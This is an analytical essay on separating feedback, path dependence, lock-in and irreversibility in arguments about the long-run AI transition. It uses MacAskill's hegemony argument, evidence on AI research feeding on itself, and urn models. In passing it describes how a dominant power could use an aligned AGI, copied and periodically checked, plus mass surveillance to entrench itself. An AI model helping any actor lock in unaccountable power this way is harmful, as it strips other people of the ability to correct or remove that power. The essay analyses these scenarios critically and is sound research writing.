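# Feedback, path dependence, lock-in and irreversibility: telling them apart when analysing the long-run AI transition

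## What the four terms mean and why they are confused

A process shows positive feedback when a change in some quantity causes further change in the same direction. It is path dependent when its state at a given date depends on earlier events that could have gone differently. A change is irreversible when the earlier condition cannot be restored, or when no one able to restore it would accept the sacrifices required. A feature of the world is locked in when it could once have gone several ways but will now very probably stay within a narrow range for some long period. Economists put much of this vocabulary together in the 1980s to explain why markets sometimes settle on one technology and stay with it. Political scientists later applied it to laws and institutions.

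The same terms now appear in debates about the artificial intelligence (AI) transition, the period in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most cognitive work, and society changes as a result. Some people in these debates argue that events in this period could shape the world for centuries, or for as long as civilisation lasts. They often start from a self-reinforcing process and conclude that its outcome will be impossible to undo. This argument has several steps in between, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

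### An argument that uses all four

The philosopher William MacAskill makes an argument of this kind in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the AI transition. He is responding to the objection that the effects of anything people do now, except causing human extinction, will eventually disappear. MacAskill replies that several developments, including space settlement and very long lifespans, could give present events a lasting effect. His discussion of rivalry between countries draws on all four ideas.

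It begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. MacAskill thinks AGI will probably arrive this century. As a rough indicator he cites Metaculus, a forecasting site, which at the time gave AGI (on one definition) a 77% chance by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He also thinks it more likely than not that AGI would bring explosive technological and industrial growth. From there the argument has five links:

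1. In an intelligence explosion, where AI capability grows faster than exponentially, even a small lead for one country or coalition could soon become a decisive advantage.
2. One country or coalition would then be far more powerful than all the others, and the long-run future would differ according to which one it was.
3. That hegemon would probably take measures to protect its position.
4. A short period of secure power could buy a longer one. Leaders who will very probably hold on for 10 years use those years to secure the next 20, and the 20 to secure 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".
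5. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

MacAskill argues that the hegemon would have both the motive and the means to entrench its power. Holding power helps people protect whatever they value. The upheaval of an intelligence explosion would give rulers a further reason to secure themselves, at least for a while, and some of the tools for doing so, such as widespread surveillance, would also reduce real dangers like easily made bioweapons. The hegemon could write a constitution, align an AGI to enforce it, keep copies of that AGI in many places, and reload the original from time to time to check whether later versions had drifted from their goals. MacAskill has since applied the escape-velocity idea to something he would welcome. He suggests in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* that short periods of collective reflection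 could extend into longer ones in the same way.

MacAskill thinks the events he describes are likely enough to matter, but he is not confident that they will happen. He allows that even a global dictator might later cede power or have a change of heart. He expects the variance in how good the future will be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

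These links need quite different evidence. Evidence on whether capability feeds on itself comes from AI research and industry. Judging whether a different leader would have meant a different future requires reasoning about a history that did not happen. Political history bears on whether a hegemon would want to entrench itself, and MacAskill draws on it, with examples ranging from the Albigensian Crusade to Pol Pot. Whether anyone could remove an entrenched hegemon depends on what the other parties can still do and what they would lose by doing it.

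### The question behind each term

| Term | Question | An everyday case where the answer is yes | What is still open in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback | Does the change drive itself? | A rush on bread: half-empty shelves bring in more shoppers | The shelves may be full again next week |
| Path dependence | Would another history have ended elsewhere? | Two friends have a regular café because it was the one open on the day they met | They can go somewhere else tomorrow |
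| Irreversibility | Can it be undone? | A candle has burnt down | Any candle left alight would have ended the same way |
| Lock-in | How long will it hold? | A household will almost certainly keep its bank for decades | It could leave by filling in a form |

Feedback can also be negative, when a change causes further change in the opposite direction, as when a thermostat turns the heating down because the room has warmed up. Increasing returns are closely related to positive feedback, and occur when an option becomes more attractive or more likely to be chosen the more often people have chosen it. Neither definition depends on where the process ends.

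The standard illustration of path dependence is the width of railway track. According to the economic historian Douglas Puffert, George Stephenson adopted a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle where he had experience. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge. If Stephenson had worked at a different group of mines, trains in North America might well run on a different gauge today.

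Irreversibility depends more on how hard a change is to undo than on whether undoing it is physically possible. Railway companies can move rails apart, but they would also have to replace or refit the rolling stock and persuade neighbouring lines to do the same. The reversal cost is whatever it would take to restore the earlier condition, and a change counts as irreversible when nobody able to meet that cost would do so within the period in question. Lock-in is a forecast that a feature will persist, and it needs a probability and a length of time. Permanence is the limiting case, in which the feature never ceases to hold.

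Four more terms come from the mathematics of random processes, and much of the literature uses them without explanation. A *state* describes a process at one moment and includes everything relevant to what happens next. In snakes and ladders, the state is the positions of the counters and whose turn it is. How the counters got there doesn't affect what happens next.

An *equilibrium* is a condition that a process has no tendency to leave. For example, when everyone in a country drives on the same side of the road, no driver gains by switching alone. In *Path Dependence* (2006), the political scientist Scott Page uses the word more broadly, for the long-run distribution of outcomes, so a process whose outcome keeps changing in a steady rotation is still in equilibrium.

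An *ergodic process* has the same long-run pattern wherever it started. If you shuffle a pack of cards for long enough, every order becomes equally likely, whatever order the pack started in. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, the economic historian Paul David (2000) defines a path-dependent process as one that is not ergodic, so its past continues to affect it however long it runs. Because this definition concerns what happens over unlimited time, "long-run path dependence" is the better name for it. Over a shorter period, even an ergodic process can show the effects of its past, as a pack does after two or three shuffles.

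An *absorbing state* is one that a process never leaves by its own dynamics once it has entered. A gambler who has lost the last coin and has no credit is in such a state. MacAskill mentions absorbing states in a footnote to the Forethought essay as one way to model lock-in. A gambler who keeps playing a fair game against a casino with unlimited funds will eventually go broke with probability one, whatever the order of wins and losses, so this final state lasts but does not depend on history. The state is absorbing within the game, but whether it is irreversible depends on whether someone outside the game can give the gambler more money.

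### Where the words come from

Much of the confusion comes from the success of one example. Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why the top row of letters on computer keyboards still spelled QWERTYUIOP when nothing in computer engineering required it. The layout emerged around 1870 from attempts to stop the typebars of an early typewriter from clashing. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs were coming onto the market. The inventors of touch typing then adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. By the mid-1890s the industry was moving rapidly towards QWERTY as its standard.

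This story contains all four ideas. Each QWERTY machine that an employer bought made QWERTY training more useful to typists, and each trained typist made the machines more useful to employers, which is positive feedback. A small early lead, due partly to chance, decided which keyboard would benefit from this feedback, which is path dependence. Retraining typists was expensive, while manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists' skills. David calls this the "quasi-irreversibility" of the investment in typing skills. The standard then persisted, and he describes it as "locked in". Because he covers all of this in six pages, readers can easily think that he has described one phenomenon.

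The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the theory in the same years and listed its parts separately. Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, names four features of choice under increasing returns: the outcome may be inefficient; market shares may become locked in, so that ordinary policy measures cannot always shift them; knowledge of supply and demand is not enough to predict the result; and the process is non-ergodic, meaning that small events do not always average out. According to the Santa Fe Institute's web page *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years. It was finally published as Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. The short version of the theory that Silicon Valley came to use goes straight from feedback to lock-in: a technology that gets ahead enlarges its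 network, gains a further advantage and can lock up much of the market.

Arthur's title is easy to misread. David calls "lock-in by small historical events" a convenient abbreviation that nobody should take too literally. The small events select which of several stable outcomes the system enters, but the stability comes from something else, such as the fact that nobody gains by being the only one to change. So evidence that a chance event picked the winner is not evidence that the winner will stay. David also complains that writers describe path dependence by its symptoms, which he compares to defining the common cold as sneezing, watering eyes and a runny nose.

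The vocabulary passed from economics into political science, where scholars used it to explain how policies and institutions persist. Page thinks it lost so much precision on the way that "path dependence" became a fashionable way to say that history matters. In his survey of the literature, he finds that writers treat four supposed causes of path dependence as more or less the same thing. He defines them as follows.

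- Increasing returns: the more people make a choice, the greater its benefits.
- Self-reinforcement: making a choice puts in place forces or complementary institutions that help to sustain it.
- Positive feedback: a choice creates benefits for other people who make the same choice.
- Lock-in: one choice has become better than any other because enough people have already made it.

Page's definitions differ slightly from those given earlier. He treats lock-in as a cause, a change in the payoffs, whereas most writers on AI use the word for the lasting result. But his criticism does not depend on the exact definitions. He points out that past laws push new laws to resemble them, whereas an exterminator targets the pests that the last treatment spared. History matters in both cases, but it encourages similar choices in the first and different ones in the second. Increasing returns therefore cannot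 be the whole explanation, and Page proves that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to have a lasting effect.

Page's political example, drawn from work by Jacob Hacker, is American health insurance. Roosevelt obtained public pensions in the New Deal but not national health care. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped firms from raising pay but not from adding benefits, so employers began to offer health cover, and unions and workers came to expect it. Page thinks that describing the spread of employer cover as increasing returns would oversimplify it. Someone who looked only for a self-reinforcing process would miss that wage controls closed off higher pay as an alternative, and that a health system that catered to firms made individual plans less attractive.

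Writers on the long-term future inherited these ambiguities and added others. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Here Are The Pathways*, traces the idea of AI lock-in to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005. In a note to the Forethought essay, MacAskill quotes Toby Ord on aspects of civilisation that are "almost impossible to change", a phrase that suggests irreversibility. MacAskill regards lock-in as basically a large amount of predictable path dependence. He reports that the word caused a lot of confusion in drafts of his essay, and he uses it only as a simplification. Yet the title of his own summary for a general audience, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, suggests that the future may soon become impossible to change, while the text is about effects that persist.

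### Feature, horizon and actors

None of the four questions can be answered until someone has specified the feature, the time horizon and the actors. To answer "Will it be locked in?", for example, an analyst needs to know what "it" is, which date the question concerns and who might interfere.

The feature is the property of the world that the claim concerns. MacAskill supplies a good test case in the Forethought essay: either the United States or China becomes the global hegemon after the creation of superintelligence. He notes that the way the hegemon governs might change dramatically over time in either case, and that the identity of the winner could still matter for the long run. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the United States comes out ahead in 2040 and still leads in 2140, after passing through three quite different systems of government. Then consider three descriptions of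 the same century:

- *Which country leads?* This was open before 2040 and has held for a hundred years. If observers in 2040 had good reason to expect as much, the feature was locked in.
- *How does the leading country govern?* This changed twice, so it was not locked in, though each new system may have depended on the one before.
- *Does any country lead at all?* If China would have become hegemon in the absence of American success, the answer is yes on either history, and this feature was not path dependent with respect to who won the race.

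These descriptions cover the same world at different levels of detail. An argument can therefore seem to prove more than it does if the feature it describes changes halfway through, say from "one country leads" to "one set of values rules". Almost anything counts as persisting if it is described vaguely enough. MacAskill gives the example of a pleasant, ordinary utopia that lasts for thousands of years. Few people would call it locked in, but it would count as a persisting state if the description were coarse enough. He also remarks that the values of the American founders have survived for over 250 years "in modified but recognisable form". Analysts need to settle beforehand how much modification such a claim allows.

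The horizon is the period over which the claim should hold. Page notes that men in early Stuart England took turns in elected office. Who had held a seat before affected who held it next, but not the long-run shares, because over many terms each eligible man served about equally often. He suggests that the settlement of the American West may have been similar, in that where people moved from 1849 to 1851 determined which regions grew in 1852, but people would eventually have gone from Ohio to California even without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill. This example changes both the feature and the horizon, from the population of one region in one year to westward expansion as a whole. Path dependence also varies in how long it lasts. An obsolete machine may stay in service because its owner has already paid for it, but Puffert finds this form of path dependence trivial because it ends when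 the machine wears out. Railway track gauge, by contrast, has outlasted all the original equipment.

The actors are the people, organisations or AI systems whose possible actions count, and whether something can be undone depends on which actors are considered. One typist in 1900 could not change the standard keyboard. A large employer could retrain its own staff on another layout, as the US Navy later did experimentally. A government could perhaps have imposed another layout on everyone, at some cost.

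The choice of which actors to count matters most when one of them is a ruler. MacAskill objects to defining lock-in as a state that society cannot escape, because in some of the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course at any time but will not. The ruler could reverse such a regime just by deciding to, while the subjects may be unable to reverse it whatever they do. An analyst who leaves out the ruler will call the regime irreversible. One who includes the ruler will have to estimate how likely the ruler is to change their mind, over ten years or over a thousand.

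## How to test for feedback, and what it does not show

Once the feature, horizon and actors are clear, an analyst can take the four claims one at a time. Arguments about the AI transition usually start with feedback because loops are easy to spot. For example, better AI speeds up AI research, and a company that sells more AI can buy more chips. Showing that such a loop exists takes little evidence, but its existence alone implies little. The analyst also needs to know four things about the loop.

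1. *The loop.* Write down every link in the circle and look for evidence of each one. "AI speeds up AI research" has at least three links: more capable systems add to research effort, more effort produces better algorithms, and better algorithms produce more capable systems.
2. *The sign.* For each link, ask whether a rise in the first quantity raises or lowers the second. The loop is positive if the number of lowering links is zero or even. In a bank run, withdrawals lower the bank's reserves and low reserves increase withdrawals, so two lowering links make a positive loop.
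3. *The strength.* Estimate how much of a change comes back after one trip round the loop.
4. *The limits.* Find the link that will weaken as the process continues, for example because researchers run short of chips, and estimate when that will happen.

Many arguments stop after the second step. A very simple example shows why that is too early.

### Positive feedback with one end point

Suppose a restaurant gets 10 customers a week from people walking past, and every two customers in one week send in one more the week after. If x(t) is the number of customers in week t, then

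x(t+1) = 10 + 0.5x(t).

This is positive feedback, because an extra customer this week brings in, on average, half an extra customer next week. A restaurant that opens with no customers has 10 in the second week, then 15, 17.5 and 18.75. Another opens with a party for 100 people and then has 60 customers, followed by 40, 30 and 25. Both approach 20 customers a week, the level at which 10 passers-by and 10 recommendations replace last week's customers. The difference between the two restaurants halves every week, and after ten weeks it is less than a tenth of a customer.

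The feedback still doubles the effect of a lasting change in conditions. If the number of passers-by who come in rises permanently from 10 to 11, the weekly total eventually rises by 2, because the extra customer brings in another half a customer, then a quarter, and so on. But the feedback does not preserve the effect of a good start. Anyone who inferred from it that the restaurant with the early lead would keep that lead would be wrong.

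The two restaurants converge because the number, 0.5, is between 0 and 1. If it were exactly 1, the original gap of 100 customers would last forever, and if it were more than 1, the gap would grow. The feedback is positive in all three cases.

The equation alone does not determine the sign of the feedback either, because it also describes a water tank that gains 10 litres a week and loses half of what it held. A higher level makes more water drain away, which is negative feedback. Weekly readings from the tank and the restaurant would look identical, so an analyst with only the readings could not tell which kind of loop produced them.

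### Three races with the same head start

The next example is closer to the arguments about AI. Let A be the level of a company's technology, and suppose that it improves according to the rule

dA/dt = A^φ.

The left-hand side is how fast A is rising at a given moment. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much the present level of A helps. If A is 1% higher, it rises about φ% faster. The feedback is positive whenever φ is above zero. Two companies might both follow this rule without affecting each other, one starting with A at 4 and the other with A at 1.

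| φ | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | see below |
| 0.5 | 10 | 49 | 36 | 1.36 | 13 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 29.6 | 7.4 | 4 | 22.2 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 20 | 1.25 | 16 | 18.75 | 0.75 |

With φ = 0.5, the leader's level at time t is (2 + t/2)² and the follower's is (1 + t/2)². The ratio between them falls towards 1, while the gap, 3 + t, keeps growing. With φ = 1, both companies grow exponentially and the leader always has four times as much as the follower. With φ = 2, the leader's level is 1/(0.25 − t) and the follower's is 1/(1 − t). The ratio reaches 16 at t = 0.2, and the leader's level becomes infinite at t = 0.25, when the follower has reached 1.33. No real technology becomes infinite, so the rule must fail before then.

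The difference arises because each company's percentage growth rate is A^(φ−1). When φ is 0.5, the leader's rate is lower than the follower's. When φ is 1, the rates are equal, and when φ is 2, the leader's rate starts out four times the follower's.

Whether a lead is growing also depends on how it is measured. In the first race, the ratio between the leader and the follower shrinks while the gap between them widens. If the numbers are army divisions, the two sides are becoming more evenly matched, since 49 divisions against 36 is a closer contest than 4 against 1. But if the numbers are savings, the richer saver can buy more with the difference than before.

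A third way to measure the lead is as a delay. Because both companies follow the same rule, the follower reaches each level a fixed time after the leader, even when growth is explosive. The delay is 2 units of time in the first race, 1.39 in the second and 0.75 in the third. A lead is therefore decisive only if the leader can use that time to stop the follower, perhaps by buying the rival company or attacking it. MacAskill's claim that a small lead could become a decisive advantage requires φ to be above 1, and also requires the leader to have a way to stop the follower and to use it in time.

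The companies in these races also learn nothing from each other. Suppose instead that each one improves at a speed equal to the square of their combined level, because researchers publish their results or change employers. Growth is still explosive, but both companies gain the same amount at every moment, so the gap between them stays at 3. By the time their combined level has risen from 5 to 50, the companies are at 26.5 and 23.5, and the early lead hardly matters. So an analyst needs to find out whether the feedback loop runs inside one company or through the whole industry.

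### Two urns with increasing returns

These examples did not involve chance. To study processes that involve both chance and feedback, mathematicians often use urn models, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn at random and then adds more balls according to a rule. Page suggests thinking of each draw as a society's choice of a new institution, with maroon balls for market institutions and brown balls for bureaucratic ones. An urn has increasing returns if drawing a colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw. The two urns below meet this condition for both colours.

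| | Pólya urn | Biased Pólya urn |
|---|---|---|
| Balls at the start | 1 maroon, 1 brown | 1 maroon, 2 brown |
| After a maroon draw, return the ball and add | 1 maroon | 1 maroon and 1 brown |
| After a brown draw, return the ball and add | 1 brown | 2 brown in period 1, 4 in period 2, 6 in period 3, and so on |
| Chance of maroon at the start, and after one maroon draw | 50%, then 67% | 33%, then 40% |
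| Chance of brown at the start, and after one brown draw | 50%, then 67% | 67%, then 80% |
| Share of brown in the long run | Could be any percentage | 100% |

In the Pólya urn, early luck has a lasting effect. After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and every number of maroon balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely. By then another ball changes the proportions by less than one percentage point, so the mixture settles close to its current proportions. One run might settle at 80% maroon and another at 63%.

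Early luck makes no difference to where the Biased Pólya urn ends up. Suppose the first three draws are all maroon, which happens about 6% of the time. The urn then has 4 maroon balls and 5 brown ones, and the chance of drawing maroon has risen from 33% to 44%. But it can never reach 50%, because every maroon draw also adds a brown ball. Sooner or later someone draws a brown ball. If that happens in period 4, the rule adds 8 brown balls and brown makes up 13 of the 17 balls in the urn. If the next draw is brown as well, it makes up 23 of 27. Maroon does have increasing returns, but those of brown are so much larger that every run ends in the same place. (Page has another urn for the opposite case, in which history matters without increasing returns.)

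Page thinks that something similar happened to cars. About a century ago, petrol, steam and electric cars all had increasing returns, with falling production costs and networks that grew with sales. Electric cars sold better than petrol cars at first. But drivers could carry petrol in a can, whereas electricity was mostly available in cities and most Americans lived in the countryside. Page guesses that petrol would win almost every time if history ran again. That is a judgement about a thought experiment, and someone could dispute it by arguing that a few more years of good electric sales would have brought power lines to the farms. But they would have to compare the feedback loops for the different kinds of car, because showing that electric cars had increasing returns would not be enough when all three kinds did.

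### Does AI research feed on itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI research has long had positive feedback loops, as most technologies arguably have. People disagree about how strong these loops are, and the phrase "recursive self-improvement" tends to hide the disagreement. Two of the paper's authors explain in a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, that some people use the phrase for any feedback from AI capability to AI progress. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI development that needs no humans. The paper therefore examines *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stopped growing.

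Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic's account of its own work. The company's engineers each merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its Claude models' research decisions with those of its human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about Anthropic's figures, Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

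These are a company's measurements of its own product, and none of them measures the strength of the feedback loop. Lines of code count equally whether or not they help produce a better model. Similarly, Claude's share of the code could approach 100% while humans still did the parts of research that limit the pace of progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that greater AI participation does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement, because each cycle's improvements must also add to the capacity for the next.

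The speed of progress is not a reliable measure of feedback either. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes that a field can speed up even while each improvement takes more work than the last, if enough extra work goes into it. The paper proposes a stricter test, in which an AI system must help build a successor that is better at improving AI. The successor must either need less work for a step of similar size or get further on the same resources. This must continue from each system to the next.

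**Measuring the strength.** Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the missing number. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. They multiply the elasticities of a loop's links to get its strength, then add the strengths of all the loops that affect the same quantity. The total has the same role as φ in the races, so progress accelerates if it is above 1.

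Their basic model has two loops. In one, today's algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first loop has a strength of 0.2 and the links in the second have elasticities of 1.5 and 0.6. The total is 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.1, and progress accelerates. If a shortage of chips then reduces the last elasticity from 0.6 to 0.4, every link is still positive, but the total falls to 0.8 and growth slows unless people or chips are added from outside.

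For the real calculation they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. They rearrange the condition into three factors and require the product to be greater than 1:

- *The return to research.* Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they take this factor to be 1. (A model's algorithms are twice as efficient if they need half the computing power to reach the same capability.)
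- *The effect of efficiency on capability.* Across past models, an increase of about 17% in computing power goes with one more point on the index. They assume that efficiency has the same effect, which makes this factor about 6.5.
- *The effect of capability on research effort.* They have almost no direct evidence on this, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

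The loop can therefore sustain itself if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI meets this condition by looking at what has changed since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity then. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff who answered a survey about Claude Mythos Preview thought that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.

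I would not put much weight on the difference between 9% and 15%.

Both numbers could easily be wrong. The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2% to 4% per point. The 15% threshold may also be too high. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but one of the other estimates they list is a tenfold increase. With that estimate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, and a return of 9% would be enough. The average since early 2025 also hides any recent strengthening. In the METR note, written in July about an earlier version of the paper, the two authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

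### After full automation

The loop may be stronger or weaker once AI does all of the research than it is today, while humans still do much of it. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) expresses the condition for that later period with a number called r, which is how many times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

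Suppose AI software becomes twice as good, so that the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work, and the doubled workforce finishes it in the same time as before. If r is above 1, the work less than doubles and the next doubling arrives sooner, while if r is below 1, it arrives later. Accumulated research then follows the same rule as the companies in the races, with r in place of φ.

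Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that r is 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r stayed at 1.2, each doubling would take about 11% less time than the one before. At 3.6 it would take about 39% less time, and at 0.4 nearly three times as long. The range therefore allows for both explosive growth and a rapid slowdown. The underlying evidence also varies, with values of about 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition.

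Davidson and colleagues estimate a chance of about 50% that the software loop alone would produce accelerating progress. They give 65% for the loop in which AI designs better chips, 80% for the one in which AI and robots build more chips, and 90% for all three together. They describe the work as a rough research note, and their estimates don't account for regulation and other human obstacles.

These figures are consistent with the finding that the loops are too weak at present, because they apply to a world in which AI has already taken over the research. But they are a reason not to treat full automation as proof of an explosion. If r were 0.8, progress would slow down even if machines did all of the research, contrary to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that if a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

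### What could weaken the loop

A feedback loop strong enough to cause acceleration may later weaken. Davidson and colleagues expect any acceleration to be one part of an S-shaped curve, because returns eventually diminish. Their example of a long acceleration is human population growth. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. Growth has since slowed because richer families have had fewer children, so one link in the loop weakened well before the population reached a physical limit such as the food supply.

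Computing power could be the weak link in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If good ideas have to be tested before they are useful, a large number of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but the results so far are inconclusive.

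Uneven progress could also end a spurt of growth. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses one unit of computing power. If AI cuts the first process's use a hundredfold and cannot improve the second, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01. Efficiency almost doubles, but further progress on the first process can save at most another 0.01 units. Cunningham and colleagues think that spurts like this are likely, because AI is better at tasks where it can check the answer easily.

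For the same reason, they think that acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, than in the broad capabilities that affect the whole economy. A claim about military or economic dominance therefore needs evidence that gains in AI research carry over to those areas, as well as evidence that AI is rapidly improving at AI research.

More capable AI also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. These loops could relieve a shortage that would otherwise stop progress, but they are slower than the software loop and depend on people outside the laboratory. In the first three months of 2026, for example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

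### Why the lead keeps changing hands

If the leading developer already had a strong feedback loop of its own, its lead should be growing. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces the Capabilities Index, found that the top position on the index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median time at the top was about seven weeks. A few weeks in first place have not been enough to secure the lead for the following year.

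The count is weaker evidence about what happens inside the companies, because release timing alone can produce turnover. Suppose two laboratories' best models both improve by one point a month, with the first laboratory always one month ahead. Each releases a model every four months, two months apart from the other. The first laboratory's releases score 1, 5 and 9, and the second's score 2, 6 and 10. The public lead changes every two months, even though the first laboratory always has the better model internally. The choice of feature also matters, since a small group of companies could keep the top position among themselves for years while the leading model changed every few weeks.

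MacAskill's argument also gives a reason to put less weight on the evidence from turnover. He expects growth to become faster than exponential, and we can learn little from a period of weak feedback about one of strong feedback. The races show how a lead could widen again. After 10 units of time with φ = 0.5, the companies stood at 49 and 36, a ratio of 1.36, so the follower had almost caught up in relative terms. If φ then rises to 2, after another 0.02 units of time the leader reaches 2,450 and the follower only 129, a ratio of 19. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large differences in capability and power.

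The reply is reasonable, but it depends on each company keeping its improvements to itself and on which feedback loop is driving progress. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in one country or company. They think one that also required AI to improve and build chips would spread power across many countries and industries.

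Future data could help show whether feedback loops operate strongly inside separate companies or mainly across the industry. If strong loops operate inside companies, the leader's margin over the second company should widen from one generation of models to the next, and changes of leader should become rarer. If the loop runs mainly through the industry as a whole, progress could accelerate while the margins stay small. Public scores would be a poor guide if companies kept their best models for internal research, so the comparison would need to include unreleased models.

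## How to test whether the outcome depends on history

A laboratory could turn a small lead into an enormous one, and the world of 2100 might still look much as it would have if a rival had won. To find out whether the early lead matters, an analyst has to compare two histories that start from the same conditions except for one early event, and see whether the results still differ at the horizon.

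Chance plays a part in most histories, so the comparison is between probabilities. Let X be the feature and T the horizon, and let a and b be two ways in which the early event could have gone. The effect of the event is

P(X at T, given a) − P(X at T, given b).

If the effect is 40 percentage points after ten years and zero after a hundred, the feature depends on that event over ten years but not over a hundred.

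The test holds the starting conditions fixed but lets the consequences of the event change. If we ask whether Stephenson's choice of gauge mattered but keep all the locomotives that engineers later built to fit it, we rule out most of its effect in advance. We also can't infer much about other events from the result for one. A country's language may depend on who won a war centuries ago but not on who won the last election.

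### Every period and the long run

Page distinguishes two ways the past can matter. A process is *outcome dependent* if what happens in one period depends on what happened before. It is *equilibrium dependent* if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on the past (long-run path dependence). Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, because the long run is made up of periods. The reverse does not hold, so historical evidence, which is often about single periods, may show only outcome dependence.

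The rotating office in Stuart England shows that an early change can affect who holds office even in the distant future without affecting long-run shares. Suppose four men take turns holding a seat for a year each, and someone swaps the first two names on the list. The swap changes who holds the seat in half of all years for as long as the rotation lasts, but each man's long-run share is still one year in four. Similarly, a historian could prove that the gold strike affected which parts of the American West grew first without showing that California would otherwise have stayed empty.

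Political power may also return to a balance after a disturbance. Page models this with a *Balancing Process*, an urn that starts with one maroon and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball, returns it, and adds a ball of the other colour, much as one party's victories may prompt its opponents to organise. The table shows the chance that a later draw is maroon, both for this urn and for the Pólya urn, where the added ball has the same colour as the one drawn.

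| Draw | Balancing urn, first ball maroon | Balancing urn, first ball brown | Pólya urn, first ball maroon | Pólya urn, first ball brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 33% | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| 10th | 49% | 51% | 67% | 33% |
| 100th | 50% | 50% | 67% | 33% |

In both urns, the colour of the first ball changes the probability of drawing maroon second by about 33 percentage points. This effect has almost gone by the tenth draw in the Balancing urn, but it never fades in the Pólya urn. After a first maroon draw, the Pólya urn holds two maroon balls and one brown, so the maroon share is 2/3. The next draw raises that share to 3/4 with probability 2/3 or lowers it to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so the average is still 2/3. An observer who watched only the first two draws would see a strong effect of history in either urn and could not tell which effect would last.

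### When the past must wash out

The *ergodic theorem* gives conditions under which the past cannot affect the long run. As Page presents it, a process has a single long-run distribution of outcomes if it meets all of these conditions:

- There are finitely many states, and the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next.
- The rules for moving between states never change.
- It is possible to get from every state to every other, perhaps by a long and unlikely route.

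In one of Page's examples, there are two parties, and each period the party in power has a 2/3 chance of keeping it. The party that started in power has a 67% chance of holding it after one period and a 50.2% chance after five.

To see why the past washes out, imagine two countries that follow these rules independently, one starting with each party in power. In any period in which their governments differ, there is a 4/9 chance that they will have the same party in power in the next one. From then on their prospects are identical, and nothing about the future depends on how they began. The chance that they have still not matched after ten periods is less than 0.3%. (In a strict rotation the two countries might never match, but their long-run shares would agree.)

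Someone who claims that an event will matter in the long run has to explain which condition fails.

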